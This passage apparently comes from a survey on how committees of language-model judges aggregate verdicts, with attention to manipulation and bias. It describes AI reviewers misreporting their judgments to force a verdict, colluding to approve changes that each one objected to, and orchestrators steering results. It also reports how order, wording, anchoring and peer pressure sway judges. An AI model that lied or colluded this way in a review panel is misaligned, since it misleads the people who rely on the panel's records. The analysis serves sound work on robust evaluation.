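Members may also revise their answers openly before the final vote. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Modelling Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, study when such revisions settle into an equilibrium under the premise-based and plurality rules. In the patch example, the outcome depends on whether the members revise in turn or at the same time. If B revises first, it lies, and the committee adopts C's view. B gets its verdict but gives up its reasons, and neither member wants to change again. If both revise at the same time, they can switch between honesty and lying indefinitely.

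### Can a model find out what the others will say?

A human judge can't normally test how a colleague would decide a case before the vote. A model that can call the other members could ask them about the patch in advance, and it might not need to learn much. In the case where B didn't know why C rejected the patch, B only had to find out whether C saw a security fault.

B would have nearly complete information if it could call the same version of C with the same instructions and question. Some doubt might remain, because in Du's experiment repeating an identical prompt changed the model's choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. That doubt might keep the cautious members in the theorems honest, but a member that weighs probabilities could treat one trial answer as good enough.

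B would know less if the orchestrator kept the panel's membership and instructions private. B could still imagine how a typical reviewer would answer, and since models often make the same mistakes, its own answer is some evidence of what the others will say. But this evidence is most useful when the members agree, and B has no reason to lie if the committee agrees with it. B has to predict a disagreement to exploit the split between A, B and C.

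What a member knows about the others also depends on the committee's format. The MARS reviewers work in parallel without seeing one another's reviews, so they can only guess what the others will say. In a debate, members see the others' latest answers and may come close to full information before the final vote without having to simulate the other members.

### Members who act together

The premise-based rule protects against manipulation by a single member with Hamming-distance preferences, but not by two acting together. If B and C each deny both premises, the committee's verdicts differ from each member's actual views on one question instead of two.

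Each would do even better if only the other lied. If B reports honestly while C keeps lying, the committee adopts B's exact view. But if both report honestly, it accepts the patch. So the pair can gain only if each trusts the other to keep to the agreement or can enforce it.

*Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, Novaro and Endriss, 2016) studies coalitions of members with Hamming-distance preferences, under rules that treat all propositions alike and favour neither a proposition nor its negation. If such a rule is also independent and monotonic, two members can't manipulate it together, but three sometimes can. The premise-based rule is not independent, which is why B and C can gain.

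With only three members and three unconnected questions, though, majority voting is safe even if all three members collude. Botan and colleagues used a computer program to list the 20 monotonic rules by which three members can decide a single proposition. When a committee uses the same rule for all three questions, only two of the 20 are vulnerable: accepting a proposition if any member supports it, and accepting it only if every member does.

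An orchestrator might require unanimity because it seems cautious. Suppose three reviewers judge three unrelated changes to a program, and each objects to a different one. If they vote honestly, the committee accepts none. If they agree to approve everything, all three changes pass, and each reviewer gets the outcome it wants on two changes instead of one. The records then show unanimous approval, even though one reviewer objected to each change.

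When a committee has more than three members and at least three unconnected questions, coalitions of three can manipulate every rule that applies the same threshold to all propositions, except trivial rules that accept or reject everything. But these coalitions can be unstable. Each of the three reviewers, for instance, would get its way on every change by secretly going back to its honest answers. Botan and colleagues prove that if members can back out like this, the rules that resist a single manipulator also resist coalitions of any size.

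Similarity between language models could make their coalitions more stable or less. Copies of one model with the same instructions may all make the same decision about whether to keep an agreement, so one copy is less likely to back out alone. But copies also tend to agree about the questions before the committee, which leaves them little to trade. Different models have more to trade but may have less reason to expect each other to keep an agreement.

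### Misreporting to help the committee

Grossi, Pigozzi and Slavkovik (2009), in *White Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, consider members who realise that the committee is about to contradict itself. Each may prefer to report judgments it doesn't hold, and accept a result it likes less than its own view, if this prevents the contradiction. The paper treats this well-meant misreporting, or "white manipulation", as a coordinated action of the whole group.

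If A, B and C vote by majority on every question, they will have this problem, because the majority accepts *p* and *q* but rejects *c*. One member can fix it by adopting another's judgment set. The committee then finds only a security fault if C adopts B's set, accepts the patch if B adopts A's, and finds only a functional fault if A adopts C's.

All three solutions are consistent, and no member has to act selfishly. But whoever persuades one member to give way to another has chosen the verdict. The final answers also look like ordinary agreement, so the orchestrator loses a useful warning. An orchestrator that tells its models to avoid contradictory collective results may therefore get consistent results but lose the models' honest judgments.

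### Do language models report strategically?

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether models act on such opportunities. It gives a model preferences, a voting rule and enough information about an election to work out whether a dishonest ballot would help it. Only one voter can manipulate at a time, and the benchmark fixes in advance how to break ties and which ballots each voting rule allows. It judges the model's ballot by how high the winner ranks in the preferences the model was given.

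The study examines how often models find a lie that would benefit them when one exists, and which voting rules make this easiest. It also varies whether the prompt encourages the model to vote sincerely, strategically, as a good citizen or as an expert. This matters because a model may vote honestly even when lying would benefit it, so a count of honest ballots alone does not show whether the model could not find the lie or would not use it.

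The benchmark tests whether models can manipulate a vote better than it tests whether they would want to, because the researchers supply the preferences. A model that votes strategically for an assigned candidate may have no preference about whether a committee accepts a patch. The benchmark also covers elections, whereas B's lie works because the committee deduces one answer from others.

A model could also have a motive that nobody assigned. Suppose a member has ethical doubts about a patch's purpose but doesn't raise them. Like Don, it might then want a verdict that it doesn't believe. Even the conclusion-based rule wouldn't protect against this, because a member that thinks the patch is sound but wants the committee to block it can vote no.

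## Does computational difficulty protect the committee?

A member can manipulate the verdict only if it finds a false report that changes it. Model B found one easily because the patch agenda has only three questions. With hundreds of linked questions, a member might have to search through an enormous number of reports, so a rule that members can manipulate in principle might be safe in practice.

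John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied this kind of protection for elections in 1989, and others later applied the idea to judgment aggregation. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Under many rules, a member can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting.
2. Under some of these rules, no fast method finds such a report whenever one exists.
3. Without a fast method, manipulators will fail or give up.
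4. So the committee is safe in practice.

The theorems about misreporting show that manipulation is possible, and complexity theory supports the claim that no fast method of manipulation always works. It doesn't clearly follow that actual manipulators will fail, because they may not need a method that always works.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists count a method as fast if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes/no problems that have a fast method. The class NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one might take very long. Manipulating the premise-based rule is in NP, because one can check a proposed lie by recounting the votes on the premises and deducing the conclusions.

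A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes and no answers makes a logical formula true. It can arise in a committee. Suppose the acceptance criterion for a patch is a complicated formula about sixty features, and A and C disagree about every feature, so B decides all sixty. If B wants the patch accepted whatever its merits, it has to find sixty answers that satisfy the formula.

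The protection rests on the widely held but unproven assumption that P differs from NP. If P equaled NP, every problem discussed in this section would have a fast method.

Under the Kemeny rule, even checking whether a proposed lie would work is hard (de Haan, 2016, *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*). The manipulator needs a report that makes every winning or tied judgment set contain the answer it wants. Problems of this form ("is there a report such that, for every possible verdict, ...?") belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ, and the hardest of them are called Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A manipulator that could instantly answer any question in NP could check each lie quickly, but it would still have to find one that works.

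### Which attacks are hard?

Endriss and colleagues, the first to study the complexity of manipulation in judgment aggregation, showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a member can reduce its number of disagreements with the result by misreporting under the premise-based rule. De Haan then showed that manipulating the Kemeny rule is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to four more rules. These rules always return consistent answers, but they can give different verdicts on the patch.

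| Rule | Which consistent judgment sets win | Result for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Slater | Those that match the most majority answers | The sets of A, B and C tie |
| MaxHamming | Those whose worst disagreement with any single member is smallest | The sets of A, B and C tie |
| Young | Those that fit the majority answers after removing as few members as possible to make these consistent | All four possible sets tie |
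| Dodgson | Those that fit the majority answers after changing as few individual answers as possible to make these consistent | The sets of B and C tie, so the patch is rejected |

The Dodgson rule rejects the patch because a single change can produce a majority for B's set or C's set, but not for A's. The majority would agree with C if B denied *p* (no functional fault) as well as *q* (no security fault), and with B if C denied both.

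The next table combines these results with others from the survey by Baumeister and colleagues. "Immune" means no member can achieve the stated aim by lying unless honesty would also achieve it.

| Rule | Attack | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion-based | A member tries to get its honest view of the conclusion adopted | Immune |
| Premise-based | A member tries to get its whole judgment set adopted | Immune |
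| Premise-based | A member tries to change the result in any way at all | Easy (in P) |
| Premise-based | A member tries to reduce its total number of disagreements | NP-complete |
| Premise-based | A member tries to get a chosen list of answers and ignores the rest | NP-complete |
| Premise-based | A briber changes members' judgment sets or single answers on premises | NP-complete |
| Premise-based | A chair adds, deletes or replaces members | NP-complete |
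| Kemeny | A member misreports, a briber changes judgment sets, or a chair adds or deletes issues | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Slater, MaxHamming, Young, Dodgson | A member misreports or a briber changes judgment sets | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Under the premise-based rule, a member that wants its whole judgment set adopted cannot gain by lying. If the committee disagrees with it about a premise, the member has already voted for its own view on that premise and lost. Changing the result in some way is easy, because the member needs only one premise on which its vote is decisive.

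Computationally hard cases can also arise with small committees. Baumeister and colleagues note that some of the results for Kemeny hold with three members and a single wanted answer, and Conati and colleagues outline a proof for MaxHamming with a committee of two. These proofs require a growing agenda but not a growing committee.

### Choosing the order of the questions

An orchestrator that chooses the order of the questions under a sequential rule can face a similar search. Baumeister, Boes and Weishaupt (2021) show in *Complexity of Sequential Rules in Judgment Aggregation* that, even with two members, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some order leads to a particular answer, such as rejecting the patch.

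Aiming for a complete judgment set is easier. That problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. It is easier because the orchestrator doesn't have to search through orders. If some order produces a given result, so does any order that begins with the majority answers that survive in that result. Twenty questions have about 2.4 billion billion orders, but only about a million possible selections of majority answers to put first.

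Suppose the orchestrator wants B's complete judgment set, which accepts *p* and rejects *q* and *c* (free of faults). The majority shares B's answers on *p* and *c*, so those two questions must come first, and the orchestrator only has to check that the answers to them imply that *q* is false. An orchestrator that wants only one particular answer on a long agenda must also work out which majority answers imply that answer.

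Showing that no order could change a particular answer is equally hard for an auditor. But the auditor can easily check whether every order leads to the same complete judgment set, because this happens only when the committee's separate answers are already consistent.

### Short agendas

All these results describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows as agendas get longer. De Haan emphasises that restricted settings may still allow efficient manipulation, and Endriss and colleagues warn against assuming that theoretical hardness gives protection in practice.

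With 20 independent premises, a member has 1,048,576 possible reports. A computer that tests a million reports per second would try them all in about a second. It would need about 13 days for 40 premises and more than 36,000 years for 60.

The search is often much shorter than these figures suggest. In a committee of three that uses the premise-based rule, a member decides a premise only if the other two disagree about it. If A and C disagree on 12 of 60 premises, B has only 4,096 combinations to try. Language models often agree with one another, even when they are wrong, so each member may have only a few decisive votes even on a long agenda.

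The Kemeny rule requires more work because the manipulator must compute a verdict for each report. With 20 independent premises, a crude search would compare each of the 1,048,576 possible reports with each of the same number of possible verdicts. The roughly 1.1 trillion comparisons would take 18 minutes at a billion per second. A judge that ranks eight outputs has only 40,320 possible rankings, so the same search would take less than two seconds.

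The orchestrator's options can be just as limited. Choosing two extra members to add to a committee is an instance of an NP-complete problem, but if the pool contains 20 models, there are only 190 pairs to test. Similarly, a briber who can change two of nine members has only 36 pairs to consider. If the briber wants a specific complete judgment set, it should have both members report exactly that set.

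### Lies that need no search

When the only conclusion is a conjunction, as in the patch example, a member that cares only about blocking it can deny every premise without knowing how the others will vote. Even a very long agenda doesn't prevent this. If a patch must pass 1,000 checks and the committee votes on each one, B can deny all 1,000 without calculating anything. A member that wants the patch accepted regardless can affirm every premise.

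B may prefer to tell only one lie, for example because a reviewer that finds 1,000 faults would look suspicious. If it knows the others' answers, it can check the premises one by one until it finds one on which its vote is decisive, which takes at most 1,000 checks.

A member that wants to minimise its total disagreements cannot gain by lying on an agenda with a single conjunction, as we saw when comparing preferences. So on such an agenda, a member either can easily find a useful lie or has nothing to gain by lying. The hardness result for members that minimise disagreements concerns agendas with many conclusions, where one false answer can gain agreement on some propositions and lose it on others.

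### Simple conclusions

Bredereck and Luo (2019) point out in *Complexity of Manipulation in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas* that earlier hardness proofs relied on long or complicated conclusions. They study committees whose conclusions are clauses, which join premises or their negations with "or". For example, "the patch is faulty" is a clause if it means the patch has a functional fault or a security fault.

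The table shows how hard it is to misreport successfully under the premise-based rule for different kinds of clauses. An if-then rule such as "if the patch changes the login code, it needs a security review" counts as a clause because it means "the patch doesn't change the login code or it needs a security review". Logicians call such rules Horn clauses.

| Form of the conclusions | Gain at least one wanted conclusion | Gain one without losing any other wanted answer | Reduce total disagreements |
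|---|---|---|---|
| Two premises, neither negated | easy | easy | easy |
| Three premises, none negated | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| If-then rules | easy | easy | NP-complete, even with two premises |
| Any clauses with up to three premises | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A member can look for a way to gain at least one conclusion it wants by finding the premises on which its vote is decisive and then checking the conclusions one by one. Gaining one without losing any others is harder because several conclusions have to hold together. Bredereck and Luo prove that, for the types of clause they consider, this second task is easy exactly when satisfiability is easy for clauses of the same type.

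An example shows the difference between two and three premises. Suppose the premises are possible faults, and a component is unsafe if it has at least one fault on its list. B considers a component unsafe because of one fault, but the committee finds none of the faults on the list. B has already voted that its fault exists, so it can change the verdict only by falsely reporting another listed fault.

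If each list has two faults, there is only one other fault to report, so B can count how many components each false report would win. A false report may also condemn components that B considers safe, and two false reports may condemn the same component, but a known graph algorithm can account for these overlaps. If each list has three faults, B may have two candidates for a false report, either of which would be enough. B's gains and losses can then both overlap, and finding the best combination of false reports becomes hard in general.

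Bredereck and Luo concluded in 2019 that their results cast doubt on whether computational difficulty is really a barrier to manipulation when formulas are realistically simple. Their extended version, *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas* (2024), however, finds that most manipulative attacks remain hard even with simple formulas. Bribery, for instance, is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when each conclusion joins just two premises with "or" and negates neither. But it becomes easy if the number of bribes stays fixed as the agenda grows.

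Their motivating example shows why neither result settles the practical question. A committee evaluates startup companies on four features and derives two conclusions, "market entering potential" and "short-term risk". Both conclusions are if-then rules with two premises, so reducing total disagreements falls in a class of problems that is NP-complete. Yet an expert who judges four features has only 16 possible reports, few enough to check one by one.

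### What a solver could find

Conati and colleagues tested how well a computer can handle longer agendas. Their program uses a maximum satisfiability solver, which looks for yes and no answers that satisfy every strict constraint and violate as few optional ones as possible. This suits the Kemeny rule well because consistency is a strict constraint and agreement with each member's answers is optional.

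The program searches for a successful report in a loop:

1. It proposes a report, together with the best consistent verdict that contains the wanted answer.
2. It looks for a verdict without the wanted answer that does at least as well under the same report.
3. If there is no such verdict, the proposed report works.
4. If there is one, the program rules out the report and tries again.

A simple version of the program rules out one report at a time, while the improved version also rules out other reports that would fail for the same reason. Under the Kemeny rule, for example, the manipulator can make an unwanted verdict less attractive only by disagreeing with it on more questions. So if a report fails because it is too close to an unwanted verdict, the program can discard every other report that is just as close.

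The researchers used 405 instances based on PrefLib, a library of preference data. In each instance, the first voter was the manipulator and wanted their favourite candidate to come first in every winning ranking. The program had 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per instance. The table gives the results for the improved version.

| Rule | Solved | Wanted result achievable | Wanted result not achievable | Unsolved |
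|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 89 | 61 | 28 | 316 |
| Slater | 169 | 66 | 103 | 236 |
| MaxHamming | 44 | 29 | 15 | 361 |
| Young | 241 | 40 | 201 | 164 |
| Dodgson | 55 | 45 | 10 | 350 |

The program left more than half of the instances unsolved under every rule except Young. This is some evidence that the difficulty extends beyond artificial worst cases. But an unsolved instance may still have a successful lie that the program would have found given an hour, or that a different method would have found immediately.

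The wanted result counts as achievable if some report by the first voter guarantees it, even an honest report. So the 61 achievable cases under Kemeny may include some in which the voter's favourite came first without any lie.

Across all five rules, the simple version of the program found 216 cases in which the wanted result was achievable, and the improved version found 241. The number of cases in which the program proved the result impossible rose much more, from 22 to 357. Conati and colleagues explain that the program may find a successful report early by luck, but it has to rule out every possible report to prove that none exists.

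A manipulator needs only a successful report, so the crude version would have worked almost as well on these instances. The large improvement mainly helps an auditor who wants to prove that a voter could not have obtained the result. At least in this experiment, computational difficulty therefore hindered auditors more than manipulators.

### When the honest verdict is hard too

Computational difficulty usefully protects a committee only if the committee can still compute its own verdict. Under the premise-based rule, it can do so quickly even when finding a useful lie is NP-complete. The argument from difficulty is therefore strongest for this rule, if the agenda is long and its conclusions overlap.

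The Kemeny rule is harder to compute. Endriss and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of answers belongs to an honest Kemeny verdict is complete for a class between NP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) examines the same question for the most important aggregation rules. Sequential rules can also be hard to compute, because at each step the committee must check whether its earlier answers already settle the next question, and each check can be as hard as satisfiability.

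An orchestrator using the Kemeny rule therefore has to keep the agenda short or run a solver. A manipulator can try every possible report on a short agenda, and a solver that computes the honest verdict on a longer one can also compute the verdict that a false report would produce.

Lying can be harder than computing the honest result. Some of the hard cases for Kemeny with three members meet List's condition for lining up the members. The majority answers are then consistent, so the honest Kemeny verdict is the majority verdict. But the manipulator has to work out what the rule would do after a false report that breaks List's condition.

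### Manipulators that can run a solver

A human judge would probably not compare 4,096 possible reports before voting. A model that can run code could compare them in a fraction of a second, and Conati and colleagues have released their program as open source. So agendas long enough to discourage a person may give no protection against a model.

Solvers do not remove the worst cases, however. If P differs from NP, every fast method will fail on some long agendas. But a manipulator may be satisfied with any result it prefers to the one honest reporting would produce. It could try a few thousand promising reports, keep the most useful one, and report honestly if none helps. The hardness results don't show how often such a search would fail.

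They also assume the manipulator knows the other members' answers at the start. A real member may not have these answers, and a solver can't supply them.

The orchestrator collects everybody's answers, so it doesn't have that problem. After seeing the answers, it can also try different premises, orders and members, and a small agenda has few combinations to test. A judge that must answer in a single response without running code is in a much weaker position, but it can still try to block a patch under the premise-based rule by denying every premise.

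## Position, order and wording effects in language-model judges

An orchestrator that asks only one question, unlinked to any other, seems unable to steer the verdict. Suppose it asks the three models only whether the patch is free of faults (*c*) and takes a majority vote. It has no premises to choose and no questions to put in order, and no member can gain by misreporting. A says yes and B and C say no, so the committee rejects the patch.

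This holds only if, as the theorems assume, members' judgments stay the same however the orchestrator arranges the vote. Language models often violate that assumption because they compute each answer from the whole prompt, including the question's wording, the order of the options and any remarks from other reviewers, rather than looking up an opinion they formed earlier. The orchestrator usually writes the prompt, so to get the patch accepted it only has to find one to which B or C answers yes.

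Researchers have measured four effects of this kind:

- Position effects: the verdict depends on which of two competing answers the judge reads first.
- Order effects: the verdict depends on the order of other items in the same prompt, such as the points on a scoring scale or the questions themselves.
- Wording effects: the verdict depends on the phrasing of the question, for example whether it is positive or negative, or whether it suggests an answer.
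- Anchoring effects: the verdict moves towards a score or verdict that the prompt attributes to somebody else.

Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same, so an experiment has to separate the effects of position, order and wording from this noise. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did this for a model that compares pairs of statements in political science studies. Given the same 493 requests a second time, the model picked the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, far more often than repetition did.

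### Which answer comes first

A position flip occurs when a judge changes which of two answers it prefers after their order is swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) traces the discovery of these flips to teams led by Lianmin Zheng in 2023 and Peiyi Wang in 2024. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who ran the broadest recent test, report in *Reliability without Validity* that earlier studies found flip rates of 25% to 50%.

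The study evaluated 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured flip rates for 17 of them on two sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, and JudgeBench has 350 harder comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
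| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Some of these flips are noise, since no judge was perfectly consistent even on repeats of the same prompt. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning, so the rates might differ in normal use.

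Stronger judges are less affected on average. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges, though on only one dataset. Among weaker judges, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them and Llama 3 8B on 76%. But general capability is a poor predictor of any one model's flip rate. GPT-5.4 was a frontier model when Norman and colleagues tested it, yet its verdicts on MT-Bench flipped three times as often as those of Claude Opus 4.6.

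How often judges flip also depends on the difficulty of the comparison. Seven of sixteen judges flipped at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, although the two steadiest judges flipped less often on JudgeBench. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Someone who wants a particular answer to win also has the most reason to interfere in these close cases.

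*Will the Judge Flip?* points out that a judge that flips on a pair, changing its pick when the order is swapped, is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy over the two orders is 50%. A flip therefore doesn't by itself make a judge less accurate, but it does mean that whoever chose the order determined which answer won.

### The order of scores and criteria

A committee that reviews a single patch has no competing answers whose order could matter, but its prompt may still list possible scores or several criteria. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of such lists matters. Six open-weight models scored stories, news summaries and chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Each model judged every item ten times, with the score descriptions in a different order each time, so each score appeared twice in each place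 on the list. A judge that ignored the order would therefore choose the score in each place 20% of the time.

On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Larger models were not always less biased, since Gemma-3-27B had a stronger bias than Gemma-3-12B. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. On the stories, GPT-OSS-20B's bias fell sharply when its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, then rose a little at high effort.

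The bias persisted on a scale with only two options, the closest case to a yes/no question. The figures in Xu and colleagues imply that Gemma-3-27B picked one of the two positions about 59% of the time on average, and GPT-OSS-20B about 52%.

Even a weak bias can change the winner when candidates are close. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once with the scores always listed from 1 to 5 and once using the average over the ten orders. The top response differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed on 21% to 38%.

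When one prompt asked for several scores, a criterion's place in the list also affected its score. Xu and colleagues found this effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion they tested. Moving a criterion from its worst place to its best raised its average score by as much as 0.80 points out of 5.

This is the closest evidence for what might happen if an orchestrator asked about *p* (no functional fault), *q* (no security fault) and *c* in a single prompt. It suggests the answer about *q* could depend on whether *q* comes first or last. But the experiment's criteria, such as fluency and relevance, were not logically linked, so the results can't show whether a model's earlier answers bind its later ones, as they do in Gold and List's account of framing. The experiment also left out the leading closed models.

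### The same question in other words

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much rewording an instruction matters after allowing for noise. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks, showing each judge every item under two differently worded instructions. For example, judges answered yes or no to whether a statement was "factually correct" under one instruction and "accurate" under another. Each judge then saw an instruction again unchanged. The table shows how often some of the judges gave the same answer twice.

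| Judge | Factual yes/no: repeated | Factual yes/no: reworded | Coherence, 1–5: repeated | Coherence, 1–5: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.4% | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.4% |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% | 94.4% | 82.0% |

Among judges that were consistent enough under repetition, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points on the factual questions, or about one changed answer in eighteen. It reduced agreement by 18.1 points on the coherence of summaries, but most of that came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted only whether a rating was high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. The loss was smaller still when judges compared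 two texts, at 3.4 points for choosing the better passage and 4.5 points for choosing the better response.

Model size did not predict stability under rewording. On the factual questions, rewording lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters by 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points, respectively. The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each pair call for the same judgment.

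Turning a positive question into a negative one can have a larger effect. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that somebody "should" or "should not" do something in each of 14 moral dilemmas. Each model answered each version 30 times. Agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" both counted as support for the action. Four small open-weight models supported the action 24% of the time in the positive version and 77% in the negative one, because they disagreed with the statement about three quarters of the time in either form.

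Most commercial models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were more stable, but agreement between models fell from 73% in the positive version to 59% in the negative one. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the framing than the non-reasoning version.

These figures overstate how often models actually reverse their judgments, because the yes/no format counts hedged answers as support. The format exaggerated support by 38% compared with human readings of a sample of the responses. The human coders found only 1 response in 198 that treated the action as allowed but not required, a view that could make it consistent to reject both "should" and "should not".

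Judges can also pay too little attention to wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the scoring criteria for 1,000 health conversations without changing the conversations or responses. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. A committee member with this weakness might accept both "the patch has no security fault" and "the patch has a security fault", which would break the rule that judgment sets must be consistent.

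The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. *FramingQA* (2026) finds that models answer inconsistently when one question names the right answer and another, about the same fact, names a wrong one. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) finds that models make systematic errors in simple numerical comparisons, and that their answers tend to shift towards a word in the question such as "more" or "less". This suggests that a judge might reach different verdicts on the same evidence when asked "is the patch less secure than before?" rather than "is the patch more secure than before?"

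### What other judges have said

Tversky and Kahneman, who ran the disease experiment, also ran the classic experiment on anchoring in people. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran a similar test on eight language-model judges and 20 texts of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from values below the acceptance threshold of 4 out of 5, so it carried no information about the text.

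The added lines, which gave the previous score and the attempt number, reduced the share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted by 22 percentage points and the share that GPT-4.1 accepted by 14. Llama 3.3 70B's acceptance rate hardly changed, so the more capable models were not safer here. Code review was the least affected task, which is mildly reassuring for a committee that judges patches. Its scores fell by an average of 0.05 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.34 for factual questions. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the previous score, because the attempt number always appeared with it. A closer look at a few models suggested that the presence of this information mattered more than the exact score.

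The effect also occurs when verdicts aren't numbers. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a judge on human-labeled classification data from industry and found that showing it a wrong earlier label changed 10.2% of its correct answers to that label.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, studied how other reviewers' opinions affect a model's judgments. Six open-weight models judged whether content was safe, using 200 items from each of six datasets. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading short statements from six simulated colleagues. All six colleagues gave the wrong label in the main condition and abstained in the control condition.

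When a model had first judged a harmless item safe, a single colleague calling it unsafe raised the share of switched verdicts by about 12 percentage points. When all six called it unsafe, 96% of these verdicts switched. For example, all six models called "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when judging alone and unsafe after reading their colleagues' statements.

Across three of the datasets, models that disagreed with their colleagues adopted their colleagues' label 75% of the time when it was "unsafe" but only 17% of the time when it was "safe". A single senior reviewer who called harmful content safe reversed 99% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts and 76% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but none of Mistral-7B's or OLMo-2-7B's.

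Hu and Qu also ran a smaller test on OpenAI models, with about 40 harmless items per dataset. Colleagues who said "unsafe" changed 78% to 95% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1-mini's, but 12% to 58% of those from GPT-5.4-mini, the newest of the three.

### Does a panel cancel the bias?

A panel corrects its members' mistakes only to the extent that they make different ones. Suppose five judges each err 20% of the time, independently of one another. The majority errs when three, four or five of them do:

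10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

If five judges each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority errs about 5.8% of the time. If all five share the same bias and err on the same items, the majority errs 20% of the time, no better than a single judge. If a shared bias misleads all five on 10% of items, and each judge errs independently on one ninth of the rest, each still errs 20% of the time overall, but the majority errs about 11% of the time.

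Majority voting can also make a panel less accurate than its average member, because it strengthens whichever answer most members favour. If a prompt misleads five independent judges so badly that each errs 80% of the time, their majority errs about 94% of the time. Hu and Qu's results for harmless items show voting both reducing and increasing errors. Their panel flagged an item only if at least four of its six models voted "unsafe".

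| Condition | Average model: false alarms | Panel: false alarms | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six colleagues abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six colleagues say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the models worked alone, voting helped, but much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. After receiving the misleading message, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. The message raised most members' error rates at the same time, so this could happen even if they shared no hidden weakness. A resistant model on the panel could not prevent the result once the message had misled four others.

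The second row also shows that being asked again in the presence of six colleagues doubled the panel's false alarms, even though the colleagues said nothing.

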